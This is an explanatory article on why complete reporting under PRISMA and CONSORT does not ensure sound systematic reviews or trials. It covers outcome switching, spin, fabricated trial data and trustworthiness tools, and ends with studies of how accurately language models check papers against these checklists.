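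| Step | What authors state under PRISMA 2020 | What assessors judge with AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The objective and the criteria for including studies | Whether the criteria suit the question and the authors fixed them in advance |
| Search | Every source, the date of the last search, and the full search strategies | Whether the search was likely to find the relevant studies |
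| Selection | How many people screened each paper, whether they worked independently, and how many papers remained at each stage | Whether at least two people took part |
| Appraisal | The tool for assessing risk of bias, and the result for each study | Whether the assessment covered the important sources of bias |
| Synthesis | The methods for combining results and the reasons for choosing them | Whether the methods were appropriate |

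### A fully reported search that is too narrow

Suppose researchers reviewing studies of exercise and falls write that they searched PubMed on 3 March 2025 for papers in English, published since 2015, with both "exercise" and "falls" in the title. They also write that they consulted no other database, register, website or reference list. This fully meets both PRISMA items on searching, and anyone could repeat the search exactly.

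It is still a poor search, because it would miss trials with "balance training" or "tai chi" in the title, trials from before 2015 or in other languages, and trials that were registered but never published. Whiting and colleagues expect reviewers to use several suitable sources, to look beyond databases (for example by checking reference lists), and to include all the ways authors might describe the topic. They recommend involving a trained information specialist, and warn that judging a search can take knowledge of both search methods and the subject.

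Trials that the search misses can change a review's result. For example, a search might find six of ten equal-sized trials. If those six show an average reduction in falls of 30% and the other four show no effect, the review will report a 30% reduction, although the average across all ten is 18%. The flow diagram will still correctly show six included trials, and every item on the checklist will be filled in.

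Another team might work with a librarian, search eight sources thoroughly, and write only that they "searched the major databases". Their report would fail both items, even though their search was much better. Such omissions are common. Page and Moher (2017), in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, pooled audits against the 2009 checklist. Among 2,382 reviews published after it came out, fewer than two-thirds gave a full search strategy for even one database, and only 21% met the item on protocols and registration.

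Page and Moher's own search was narrow but completely described. They searched one database for papers that named PRISMA in the title or abstract, and one person screened all 5,001 results. They disclosed this and argued that searching other databases would not have changed their overall findings. This approach is reasonable for a survey of a research field, but it would be a serious weakness in a review of whether a drug works.

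### Reviews scored on both scales

Rainkie, Abedini and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed comparison in *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews and meta-analysis with protocols*. They scored 51 reviews of diabetes drugs, all with publicly available protocols, against PRISMA 2009 for reporting and AMSTAR 2 for methodological quality. The reviews met an average of about 25 of the 27 PRISMA items (93%), but 32 rated critically low on AMSTAR 2 and another nine rated low. The correlation between the two scales was 0.56, so PRISMA scores accounted for about 31% of the variation in AMSTAR 2 ratings.

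Rainkie and colleagues also list the scores of each review, which can be grouped as follows:

| PRISMA score (of 27) | Reviews | High | Moderate | Low | Critically low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 26 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 25 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 22 to 24 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Of the 22 reviews that missed at most one item, 14 (64%) were rated low or critically low. Lower PRISMA scores were more informative, since only two of the other 29 reviews were rated moderate and none were rated high. The evidence that a perfect score is a good sign comes from only eight reviews, which differ from the next group by a single item. The raters' agreement on PRISMA items was only moderate after correcting for chance, so a one-point difference may mean little.

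More recent results are more favourable. Khan, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting and methodological quality of systematic reviews underpinning clinical practice guidelines*, scored 90 reviews that eight guidelines on low back pain cited to support their recommendations. They met 83% of PRISMA items on average, a lower share than the diabetes reviews, yet 22 rated high on AMSTAR 2, 54 moderate, 10 low and only 4 critically low. Reviews with better AMSTAR 2 ratings tended to have higher PRISMA scores.

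The raters probably applied AMSTAR 2 more leniently than its developers intended. Khan and colleagues list two critical areas, the justification of exclusions (46%) and the check for publication bias (47%), among the main weaknesses. Under the published rules, many more than 14 reviews should then have fallen in the bottom two classes, whether those percentages refer to reviews that met the standard or to reviews that failed it, unless most of the shortfall came from partial answers, for which the raters gave half a point.

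*Efficacy and safety of vitamin D in the treatment of asthma* (2026) rated the reporting of 21 reviews with PRISMA 2020 and their methods with AMSTAR 2. Seven reviews were of high quality on both scales, two only on PRISMA and two only on AMSTAR 2. The strongest correlation between PRISMA and AMSTAR scores, 0.83, comes from *A systematic review of the quality of distal radius systematic reviews* (2019), which covered 41 reviews of treatments for wrist fractures and used the original, 11-item AMSTAR. Those reviews met only 59% of PRISMA items on average. The diabetes reviews all had nearly complete reports, and a correlation tends to be weaker when scores hardly vary.

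### Why the scales partly agree by design

As with trials, reporting and quality scores for systematic reviews correlate partly because they measure some of the same things. At least 12 of the 16 questions in AMSTAR 2 have a close counterpart in PRISMA 2020, including those on the protocol, the search, the number of people who selected studies, and conflicts of interest. Shea and colleagues tell raters to answer "no" when a review gives no information, so authors who had two people screen every paper but forgot to mention it lose credit on both scales.

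Some AMSTAR 2 questions are only about reporting, such as whether the authors provide a list of excluded studies. That question is critical, so a review without the list can rate no better than "low". The 2009 PRISMA checklist had no item for citing excluded studies, which meant a review could meet every item and still rate low or worse. *Quality Assessment of Systematic Reviews on Gluteal Augmentation* (Bertulla and Raposio, 2026) found that none of 13 reviews of buttock enlargement surgery provided the list. That omission alone kept all 13 from rating above low, and 11 had enough other critical flaws to rate critically low.

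Protocols had a similar effect in the diabetes sample. When Rainkie and colleagues gave every review full credit for its protocol, the number rated critically low fell from 32 to 17. So some of the critically low ratings reflected poor documentation of the plan more than poor work on the review itself. But 37 of the 51 reviews were still rated low or critically low, and Rainkie and colleagues concluded that a PRISMA score cannot replace a judgement of quality.

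### PRISMA cited as a method

Many authors cite PRISMA as if it told them how to do a review. Østengaard, Korfitsen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews*, took a random sample of 200 reviews that cited PRISMA 2020 and examined every sentence about how the authors had used it:

| How the authors described using PRISMA 2020 | Reviews |
|---|---|
| As a guide to reporting | 41 (20.5%) |
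| Unclear, for example "we followed" PRISMA | 48 (24.0%) |
| For something else, usually as a guide to conducting the review | 111 (55.5%) |

Some authors wrote that they had used PRISMA to guide their electronic search. It cannot have guided them much, because it calls for authors to name the databases they searched but does not recommend any databases. It also calls for them to name the tool they used to assess risk of bias, but does not specify which tool to choose or how to apply it. Østengaard and colleagues suggest that authors may take PRISMA's reporting recommendations as a preference for certain methods, and recommend the *Cochrane Handbook* for advice on conducting a review.

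The study examined authors' wording, not their methods, so it does not show that these reviews were worse than the others. Some authors may have followed a proper handbook but described their methods carelessly. The wording is common even among people who study the quality of reviews. Bertulla and Raposio write that they conducted their review in accordance with PRISMA, and Rainkie and colleagues write that they "conducted and reported" theirs that way. Østengaard and colleagues would classify the first description as misuse and the second as unclear.

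A claim to have used PRISMA is also weak evidence that the report is complete. *Association of Use of GRADE, Protocol Registration, and Journal Impact Factor* (Tsuge, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) scored 219 reviews from rehabilitation journals. The 107 reviews that reported using PRISMA 2020 met a median of 28 PRISMA items and sub-items, compared with 27 for the rest. After adjustment for other characteristics, the difference was 0.45 items (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 1.45). AMSTAR 2 scores were practically the same in both groups.

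The comparison may understate the benefit of PRISMA. Thirty-three of the reviews came out in 2020, before the new guideline, and their authors may have used the old one. The analysis also adjusted for protocol registration and the use of GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence. PRISMA 2020 has items on registration and certainty, so this adjustment could remove part of any benefit. But even without adjustment, the difference was only 1.3 items on a list of about 42, and it was not statistically significant.

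Reviews that used GRADE met 4.3 more PRISMA items after adjustment than reviews that did not. They also scored 2.5 points higher on AMSTAR 2, even though it has no question about the certainty of the evidence, which is what GRADE rates. Authors who use GRADE have probably had more training in review methods, or work with someone who has.

Two studies of systematic reviews in cosmetic surgery reached different results. *Evaluating the Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses About Breast Augmentation* (2021) examined 22 reviews and found higher AMSTAR scores among those that adhered to PRISMA (P = .03), although none reached the threshold for good quality. In Bertulla and Raposio's sample of 13 reviews, seven of the nine that reported following PRISMA were rated critically low, as were all four that did not report following it. The difference was not significant, but with so few reviews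 and almost no variation in their ratings, the study had little power to detect one.

Most journals require a PRISMA checklist with a submitted review, according to *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* (2023), but do not necessarily verify it. Submitted CONSORT forms have the same weakness. The guidance adds that PRISMA is most useful while authors are still developing a review and can change their methods.

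### Redundant reviews

Reviews have multiplied while reporting guidelines have spread. According to figures cited in *Quality of systematic reviews and meta‐analyses in dermatology* (2024), the number of systematic reviews in PubMed increased by 2,728% between 1991 and 2014 and the number of meta-analyses by 2,635%, while the total number of items increased by 153%. Some of the new reviews were needed to keep up with new studies, but many addressed the same topics as earlier reviews. *Insights into systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (2026) cites a study by Siontis and colleagues in which 65% of overlapping meta-analyses included no additional outcomes.

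In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned of the mass production of redundant, misleading and conflicted reviews. According to *Definition, harms, and prevention of redundant systematic reviews* (2023), redundant reviews waste money and effort that could have gone into research people needed, and may also reduce trust in reviews generally.

PRISMA's contribution to this is unclear, because the growth figures start 18 years before the first PRISMA statement and do not separate its effect from those of easier database access, pressure to publish or the growth of research itself. Its familiar list of headings may have made it easier to write a review that looks rigorous. PRISMA does not prevent redundancy. Authors have to explain why they did the review in the context of existing knowledge, but they can meet that item with a weak reason for repeating earlier work.

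PRISMA's defenders can reply that it made poor reviews easier to recognise. Whiting and colleagues say it improved reporting, which helped readers judge whether reviewers took proper steps against bias. Their pilot of ROBIS gives this some support. Cochrane reviews usually describe their methods in more detail than other reviews, and two assessors disagreed on 2 of 20 ratings for Cochrane reviews, compared with 12 of 20 for the others. However, the Cochrane reviews also tended to be better, which may have made them easier to rate.

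The evidence that PRISMA improved reporting is also limited. Page and Moher found no prospective, controlled study of its effect, only comparisons between journals or over time. Someone also still has to check each review for flaws, which took raters 15 to 32 minutes per review in a test of AMSTAR 2, not counting the time to read it.

Reviews of catheter ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by destroying small areas of heart tissue, show that complete reporting exposes some errors but not others. *Assessment of Redundant Meta-Analyses on Catheter Ablation of Atrial Fibrillation* (2024) describes a meta-analysis that was supposedly limited to randomised trials but also included cohort studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment. A reader can catch this from the list of included studies, which is an item on the PRISMA checklist. The same article reports that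 the cardiologist Milton Packer examined 14 meta-analyses on the topic and found numerous errors in the extraction and analysis of data from the original trials. Someone has to check the original trials to find a wrong number, because even a complete account of who extracted the data, and how, would not reveal it.

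## Problems that a complete report can hide

Trials can also have faults that a complete report does not reveal. Authors can precisely define an outcome they chose after seeing the data, or fully describe an analysis of patients who never existed. To find such faults, someone has to compare the paper with an independent record, such as the trial's registration.

### Outcomes that changed without notice

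A trial usually has one or two primary outcomes, on which the main conclusion rests, and a longer list of secondary ones. Investigators should choose both before the trial starts, because choosing after seeing the results makes it easy to find an apparent benefit. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and the investigators measure 12 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the paper presents that outcome as the main one and omits the rest, the trial will appear successful.

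Under CONSORT 2025, authors should define their prespecified outcomes (item 14) and report important changes, including any outcomes they added later (item 10). Switching outcomes without declaring it therefore breaks the guideline. But a rater who has only the paper sees a well-defined outcome and no mention of changes, which is also what they would see if nothing had changed.

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) looked for switched outcomes in all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers. For each trial, the team used the protocol from before the trial began or, if none was public, the registry entry from that time. One researcher searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. The team counted a changed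 outcome as correctly reported if the authors had disclosed the change.

The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. Thirteen papers left out at least one primary outcome. The papers also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new, an average of more than five per trial. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials (87%) and sent the journal a correction letter for each of these trials.

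| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 32 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 53 | 11 | 0 |
| *Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 192 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 63 | 20 | 0 |

A single missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter, so the 87% does not measure how many trials misled readers about a treatment. Goldacre and colleagues also did not test whether the changes favoured significant results. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had examined this, and switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials.

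Some discrepancies are hard to spot even with the right documents. In a trial of a hepatitis C drug, the investigators had planned to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* told journalists that the paper did report this, and pointed to a table with results for "week 4". But those results were from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment.

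### Why the editors disagreed

The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial, and the *Lancet*'s editors never said whether they thought the outcomes were correctly reported. Editors at the other three journals disputed the criticism.

In emails that Goldacre and colleagues published, editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that they found parts of CONSORT useful but "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". They said that they had no space for every secondary outcome and that interested readers could compare the paper with the registration and the protocol. In reply to later letters, the editors wrote that the papers were faithful to the protocols and that they had found no clinically meaningful discrepancies.

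The *Annals* editors argued that planned outcomes sometimes prove poor or wrong, and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". They said they relied mainly on protocols and described registry entries as often vague or outdated. Their editor in chief, Christine Laine, told Peter Doshi of the *BMJ* (2016) that staff physicians and statisticians had thoroughly reviewed the material again. The *JAMA* editors considered the letters repetitive and lacking in detail, and thought inaccurate registry entries were more the responsibility of the people who oversee the registries.

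Some of this is persuasive. For 38 of the 67 trials, the team found no public protocol dated before the trial began and had to look elsewhere for the planned outcomes. For one *Annals* trial, it found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period. In such a case, a mismatch between plan and paper may only show that the plan was unclear. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also had the best record on primary outcomes, and 19 of its 22 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began.

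The argument about space is weaker, because the same journal's papers had room for 63 undeclared new outcomes, and the team would have accepted results in an online appendix. Readers could check the outcomes themselves, but checking took the team one to seven hours per trial. None of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began. In April 2016 the journal began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned.

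The editors were right that investigators can have good reasons to change an outcome. Under CONSORT, authors need only state the change and the reason, which takes a sentence or two and lets readers decide whether the change matters. Altman, Moher and Schulz (2017), in *Harms of outcome switching in reports of randomised trials*, wrote on behalf of the CONSORT group that when authors substitute outcomes after a trial has started, readers have to worry that the authors knew the data when they made the change.

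### Conclusions that claim too much

Authors can also report the planned outcome correctly and then write a conclusion that it does not support, which researchers call spin. *“Spin” in wound care research* reports that Isabelle Boutron and colleagues, whose 2010 study introduced a way of classifying spin, wrote that it may come from ignorance, unconscious bias or intent to deceive.

For example, patients' average pain might fall from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale with a new treatment and from 7 to 5.2 with a placebo. The two groups improved by almost the same amount, but the authors can truthfully write that pain fell significantly in the treated group, and many readers will conclude that the treatment worked.

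Of 205 trials published in December 2006, Boutron and colleagues examined the 72 whose primary outcomes showed no significant difference. They found spin in 49 of the abstracts (68%) and 44 of the main texts (61%). *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients*, which adopted their definitions, reports that they rated the spin as severe in the conclusions of 33% of the abstracts and 26% of the main texts.

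A more recent study, *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%) for trials with non-significant primary outcomes, nearly always in the conclusions. In the abstracts' results sections, the most common form was a focus on improvement within one group, as in the pain example. This suggests that spin is still a problem, but the higher percentage doesn't show that it has become more common, because the study had a small sample and covered only one specialty.

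CONSORT covers spin in item 29, under which authors should give an interpretation "consistent with results" that balances benefits and harms. A page number on the completed checklist shows only that the paper contains an interpretation, and almost every paper does. A rater can judge whether the interpretation fits the results by comparing the conclusion with the result for the primary outcome, so spin is easier to detect from the paper alone than a switched outcome. But the rater has to know which outcome was primary. In the dentistry study, the assessors worked this out from the sample size calculation for 28 of the 51 trials. A registry entry can settle the question, unless the authors registered the trial after they knew the results.

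Registration does not stop authors from overstating their results. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* examined 78 acupuncture trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in the abstract's conclusion for 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance (48%) and 17 of the 26 unregistered trials (65%). With so few trials, chance could easily explain the difference.

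### False data

A paper based on invented data can report every item on a checklist. It can describe a central telephone service for randomization that nobody called and a flow of participants who never enrolled. Papers usually give only averages and percentages, which offer few clues that the data were invented. A spreadsheet of every participant's measurements contains thousands of values, and invented values often form patterns that real ones do not.

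John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020 for false data (Carlisle, 2020, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*). He counted data as false if they included copied figures or tables, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values or incorrect calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its faults would have led to retraction if discovered after publication. He had spreadsheets of individual patients' data for 153 of the trials.

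| Carlisle's finding | Trials with individual data (153) | Trials without (373) |
|---|---|---|
| False data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Of these, "zombie" trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The two groups of trials differed because of how the journal requested spreadsheets. At first it asked for them only when something looked suspicious, and from early 2019 it asked all authors from the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts. Part of the gap between 44% and 2% may therefore reflect which trials Carlisle examined closely. In an editorial on the study, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) called the 153 trials "a biased, select sample".

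Carlisle's figures also allow a fairer comparison, between trials from the same country before and after the policy changed. Among trials from mainland China, he found false data in 4 of the 47 submitted before March 2019, when the journal rarely asked for spreadsheets, and in 23 of the 49 submitted afterwards, when it had them for nearly all. Submissions probably did not get that much worse within a year, so most of the increase must come from having the data. In his statistical analysis of all the trials, the period made no difference once he accounted for whether he had a spreadsheet.

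Carlisle's methods were fairly simple. He coloured the cells of each spreadsheet by value, looked for repeated sequences, and compared the averages with those in the manuscript. One trial had gone through five revisions when *Anaesthesia* published it in March 2019, the same month the journal requested its data. The trial's spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw many copied segments. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

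A few manuscripts had problems that could be detected without a spreadsheet of the data. One reported 32 patient counts, all of them even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent, the probability of this would be about one in four billion.

Carlisle acknowledges that his study's main weakness is that it records his own opinion. Nobody else rated the trials independently, and he was readier to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. His category of false data also includes errors that may have been honest. But he probably missed some problems, since he found others only on a second or third look. Ioannidis thinks that Carlisle caught mainly clumsy fabrication and missed more skilful work.

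Ioannidis's estimate that hundreds of thousands of false trials exist is much less reliable. He multiplied the rates of false trials in Carlisle's sample by the number of trials registered in each country, and allowed for unregistered trials. Some rates came from very few trials. Iran's, for example, was three out of four.

Researchers have also looked for false data in published averages. If chance decided who received which treatment, the groups' average ages and weights should differ by about as much as chance predicts, neither much more nor much less. Carlisle applied this idea to one researcher's trials in 2012, and the investigation that followed led to 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables*. A similar study of spinal trials, *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, found no sign of widespread non-random allocation.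 This is only partly reassuring, because about 86% of the zombie trials in Carlisle's later study had unremarkable baseline averages.

*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that the problematic trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but little else reliably distinguished them from the rest. Finding them often depended on individual patients' data, which are frequently unavailable after publication. A journal is in a better position to ask for these data at submission, when authors still want their paper accepted.

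### Tools for judging whether a trial can be trusted

People who write systematic reviews rarely have such spreadsheets, and the tools they usually use to assess risk of bias don't test whether the reported methods and data are genuine. Several groups have therefore built separate checklists for trustworthiness, including *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* describes how Alfirevic and colleagues applied another checklist to 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews of pregnancy and childbirth. They judged that 95 of the trials (25%) should be excluded. Excluding them changed 14 of the reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six.

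Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) developed *INSPECT-SR* to replace this variety with an agreed list. They asked more than 100 people with relevant experience to rate 76 possible checks, and kept 21. The tool covers four areas: notices issued after publication, such as retractions; the conduct and governance of the trial; the text and figures; and the results. Reviewers rate their concern about each area and then about the whole trial. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that reviewers do this before assessing risk of bias, exclude trials that raise serious concerns, and test whether including those that raise some concerns changes the review's result.

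Forty people tried a draft of INSPECT-SR and took a median of 45 minutes to assess each trial. Thirty-seven of them thought their judgements were reasonable. That shows the tool is usable, but not how many false trials it catches or how many good ones it rejects. It is practical for reviewers because it does not require individual patients' data, but Carlisle's results suggest that without those data it will miss many fabricated trials. In October 2025 the team was still developing an extension, INSPECT-IPD, for reviewers who can obtain the data. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that INSPECT-SR is not a test for fraud, since honest mistakes can ruin a trial too.

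The papers presenting TRACT and INSPECT-SR both overstate the share of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* that were fabricated or problematic. They cite 26%, but this was the share of zombies among the 153 trials with spreadsheets. Carlisle classed 8% of all submissions as zombies. The true share could be higher, because he could not closely examine most of the other submissions.

### Accurate papers that add little

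A paper can describe real data and a correct calculation and still be of little use. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) examines papers that used NHANES, a large American survey of health and nutrition whose data anyone can download, to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. An average of four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers, contributed to the increase, but do not attribute any particular paper to either.

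Twenty-eight of the papers reported a factor associated with depression, and each treated its result as if it were the only one anybody had tested. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for testing many hypotheses on the same data, and only 13 of the 28 associations remained statistically significant. Under this correction, the thirteenth-lowest p-value had to be below about 0.006 instead of the usual 0.05. The appropriate correction is debatable, because nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested and left unpublished.

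Many papers also used only some of the available years without explaining why, including ten of 14 on one measure of inflammation. Two examined the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. Even when a paper states its years clearly, readers cannot tell whether the authors tried other years first.

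Suchak and colleagues did not score these papers against STROBE, the guideline for observational studies, so the papers' completeness is unknown. But the researchers point out that the data and statistics in such a paper may be sound on their own. Someone can see the problem only by looking at the other papers, or at a record of what data were extracted. They recommend that data providers require an application before access, as UK Biobank does, and that each paper cite an account number that others can audit. That would help expose a search for significant results, but people would still have to judge whether the question was worth asking.

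### Records outside the paper

It would be unfair to blame CONSORT for missing these faults, because its developers never meant it to assess quality. A list of what to report cannot detect invented patients. It is still a mistake to treat a complete report as proof of a sound study. Goldacre and colleagues argue that journals encourage this mistake when they publicly endorse CONSORT but don't enforce its requirements on outcomes.

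Four items in the current version, which Hopewell and colleagues describe, help readers compare the paper with outside records:

| CONSORT 2025 item | What authors should state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The registry, registration number and date | Whether the authors registered the trial before it began, and with which outcomes |
| 3 | Where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan | Whether the authors had planned the outcomes, time points and analyses they report |
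| 4 | Where and how to obtain individual participants' data and the statistical code | Whether the data contain copied or impossible values, and whether they produce the published results |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, with reasons | Whether the authors disclosed the differences that the other records show |

These items are useful only if the records exist and readers can obtain them. One *Annals* paper stated that the protocol was available on request. When the COMPare team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential, and the journal later corrected the statement. Any rater who didn't request the protocol would have accepted the original statement. Authors can probably also meet item 4 by explaining that they will not share their data, which is honest but gives readers nothing to check.

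Authors often omit these items too. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* scored trials from a Korean nursing journal against CONSORT 2025. None of the trials published from 2011 to 2020 reported the open science items, compared with 75% of those from 2021 to 2024. All of the trials came out before CONSORT 2025, so their authors could not have followed it, but readers of the older papers still have little to compare them with.

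The records also differ in how independent they are of the investigators. A registry keeps a dated entry, and ClinicalTrials.gov also keeps earlier versions, so investigators cannot change the plan unnoticed after seeing the results. A spreadsheet comes from the investigators, usually after many rounds of cleaning, and a careful fabricator can produce a convincing one. Ioannidis adds that even genuine data show little about how staff randomised patients or concealed the allocation. Checking this requires records from the trial itself, like those showing that cancer trials had concealed allocation even though their papers did not mention it.

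Checking for these problems takes time. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, and the COMPare team found the work too heavy to continue beyond the original six weeks. Journals could check outcomes with less work. The COMPare team had to be almost certain of a discrepancy before it wrote a public letter, but an editor who notices one can send the manuscript back and ask the authors to explain it.

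## Language models as checkers of checklists

Few journals have the resources to check papers by hand, but a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can read a paper and answer questions about it within minutes. Researchers have tested how well these answers match those of trained human raters, and one team has used a model to score more than 21,000 trials.

### One paper and one item at a time

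In the simplest procedure, researchers give the model the full text of a paper and one checklist item. The model writes a short reason, returns a verdict of "met" or "not met", and then receives the next item. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used this method with the 2010 version of CONSORT and also asked the model how confident it was in each verdict.

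Researchers test a model by comparing its verdicts with human ratings. Precision is the share of the model's "met" verdicts that the human raters agree with. Recall is the share of the items the raters consider met that the model also marks as met. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Srinivasan and colleagues first tried four models on 50 trials in which people had already labelled the sentences dealing with each item:

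| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 85% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 75% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 97% | 77% | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 (a small open model) | 67% | 90% | 63% | 0.74 |

F1 can overstate a checker's performance when most items are met. These figures imply that about 75% of the items were met, so a program that always answered "met" would also have had an F1 of 0.86 without finding any omissions. By the same calculation, GPT-4o mini caught about 93% of the omissions, but it also rejected 23% of the items that the papers did report, so only a little over half of its "not met" verdicts were right.

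Four of the five authors then reviewed GPT-4o mini's answers for 70 papers from the larger collection. They judged 81% of the answers correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. The article's figure of 91.7% agreement with experts includes the partly correct answers. The reviewers were judging answers that came with written reasons, which may have made them more likely to agree than if they had first rated the papers themselves.

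### Twenty-one thousand trials

Srinivasan and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini on 21,041 openly available trial reports and kept only its high-confidence verdicts, about 91% of the total. Average adherence to the CONSORT checklist rose from 27% of items in trials published from 1966 to 1990, before the checklist existed, to 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 to 2024.

Over the whole period, 96% of the papers explained the scientific background, but only 16% described the mechanism for allocating participants and 2% gave the location of the protocol. Recent papers probably do better on allocation. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025), experts rated 150 trials from 2020 to 2025, and 62% failed the item on allocation concealment. Adherence varied by field, from 35% in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology. Trials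 regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration were not reported more fully than other trials. They met 61% of items, compared with 67% for the others, a difference that Srinivasan and colleagues consider too small to matter in practice.

One of the model's main errors was marking items as unreported when they concerned events that had not happened in the trial. Investigators who never changed their outcomes, for example, may not mention the subject. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore dropped four items that fewer than 5% of papers reported: changes to the methods after the trial began, changes to the outcomes, interim analyses and stopping rules, and the reason the trial ended. They acknowledge that this probably makes the model look better than it is.

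He and colleagues applied the opposite rule. Their experts counted silence about such events as a failure to report, so models that answered "not applicable" were marked wrong. A model cannot satisfy both rules, because a paper that never mentions a change of outcome passes under one and fails under the other, whether or not its outcomes changed.

Srinivasan and colleagues also state that they assessed "the presence of reporting elements rather than their quality or accuracy". An adherence of 57% therefore means that the model found a relevant statement for 57% of the items, whether or not those statements were true or detailed enough to be useful.

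In *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried to measure detail by dividing 83 items from SPIRIT and CONSORT, most of which have several parts, into 119 narrower questions. GPT-5 answered these with an F1 of 0.82 when another program first picked out the relevant sentences, and 0.89 when experts picked them. In a small test with ten of the questions, it scored only 0.48 working from the full text. Jiang and colleagues warn that a verdict on a whole paper can look accurate even if the model has not found the passage that supports it.

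A model may also accept an answer that a person would reject. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) presents an AI agent that analyses clinical data and writes up the results. A Claude model judged that three of the agent's reports met 96% of checklist items on average, while a human evaluator judged that they met 82%. The model accepted code "available upon request", but the human wanted a public repository. The model also often missed errors in figures.

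### Omissions are harder to find

Editors mainly want a checker to find what is missing, and many models are worst at this. He and colleagues tested 16 models on their 150 trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best, agreed with the experts on 81% of items, but a checker that always answered "compliant" would have agreed with them on 70%. Gemini's F1 was 0.89 for items that the papers reported, but no model had an F1 above 0.39 for items that the papers reported inadequately or not at all.

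The models also often cited a description of the random sequence as evidence that the investigators had concealed the allocation, a mistake authors make on their own checklist forms too.

The design of the test probably made the models look worse at finding omissions. He and colleagues asked about all 37 items at once and told the models to list only those that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item a model overlooked counted as compliant. Srinivasan and colleagues required a separate verdict on each item, and their model erred in the other direction, by rejecting too many items.

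Research on medical notes supports the idea that separate questions help. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study from the company Composo, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made flawed copies of accurate consultation notes by removing, adding or altering one fact. Models then scored each note against the transcript of the consultation. They gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of two such methods found only 37% of the notes with an omission and raised a false alarm on 6% of the complete ones.

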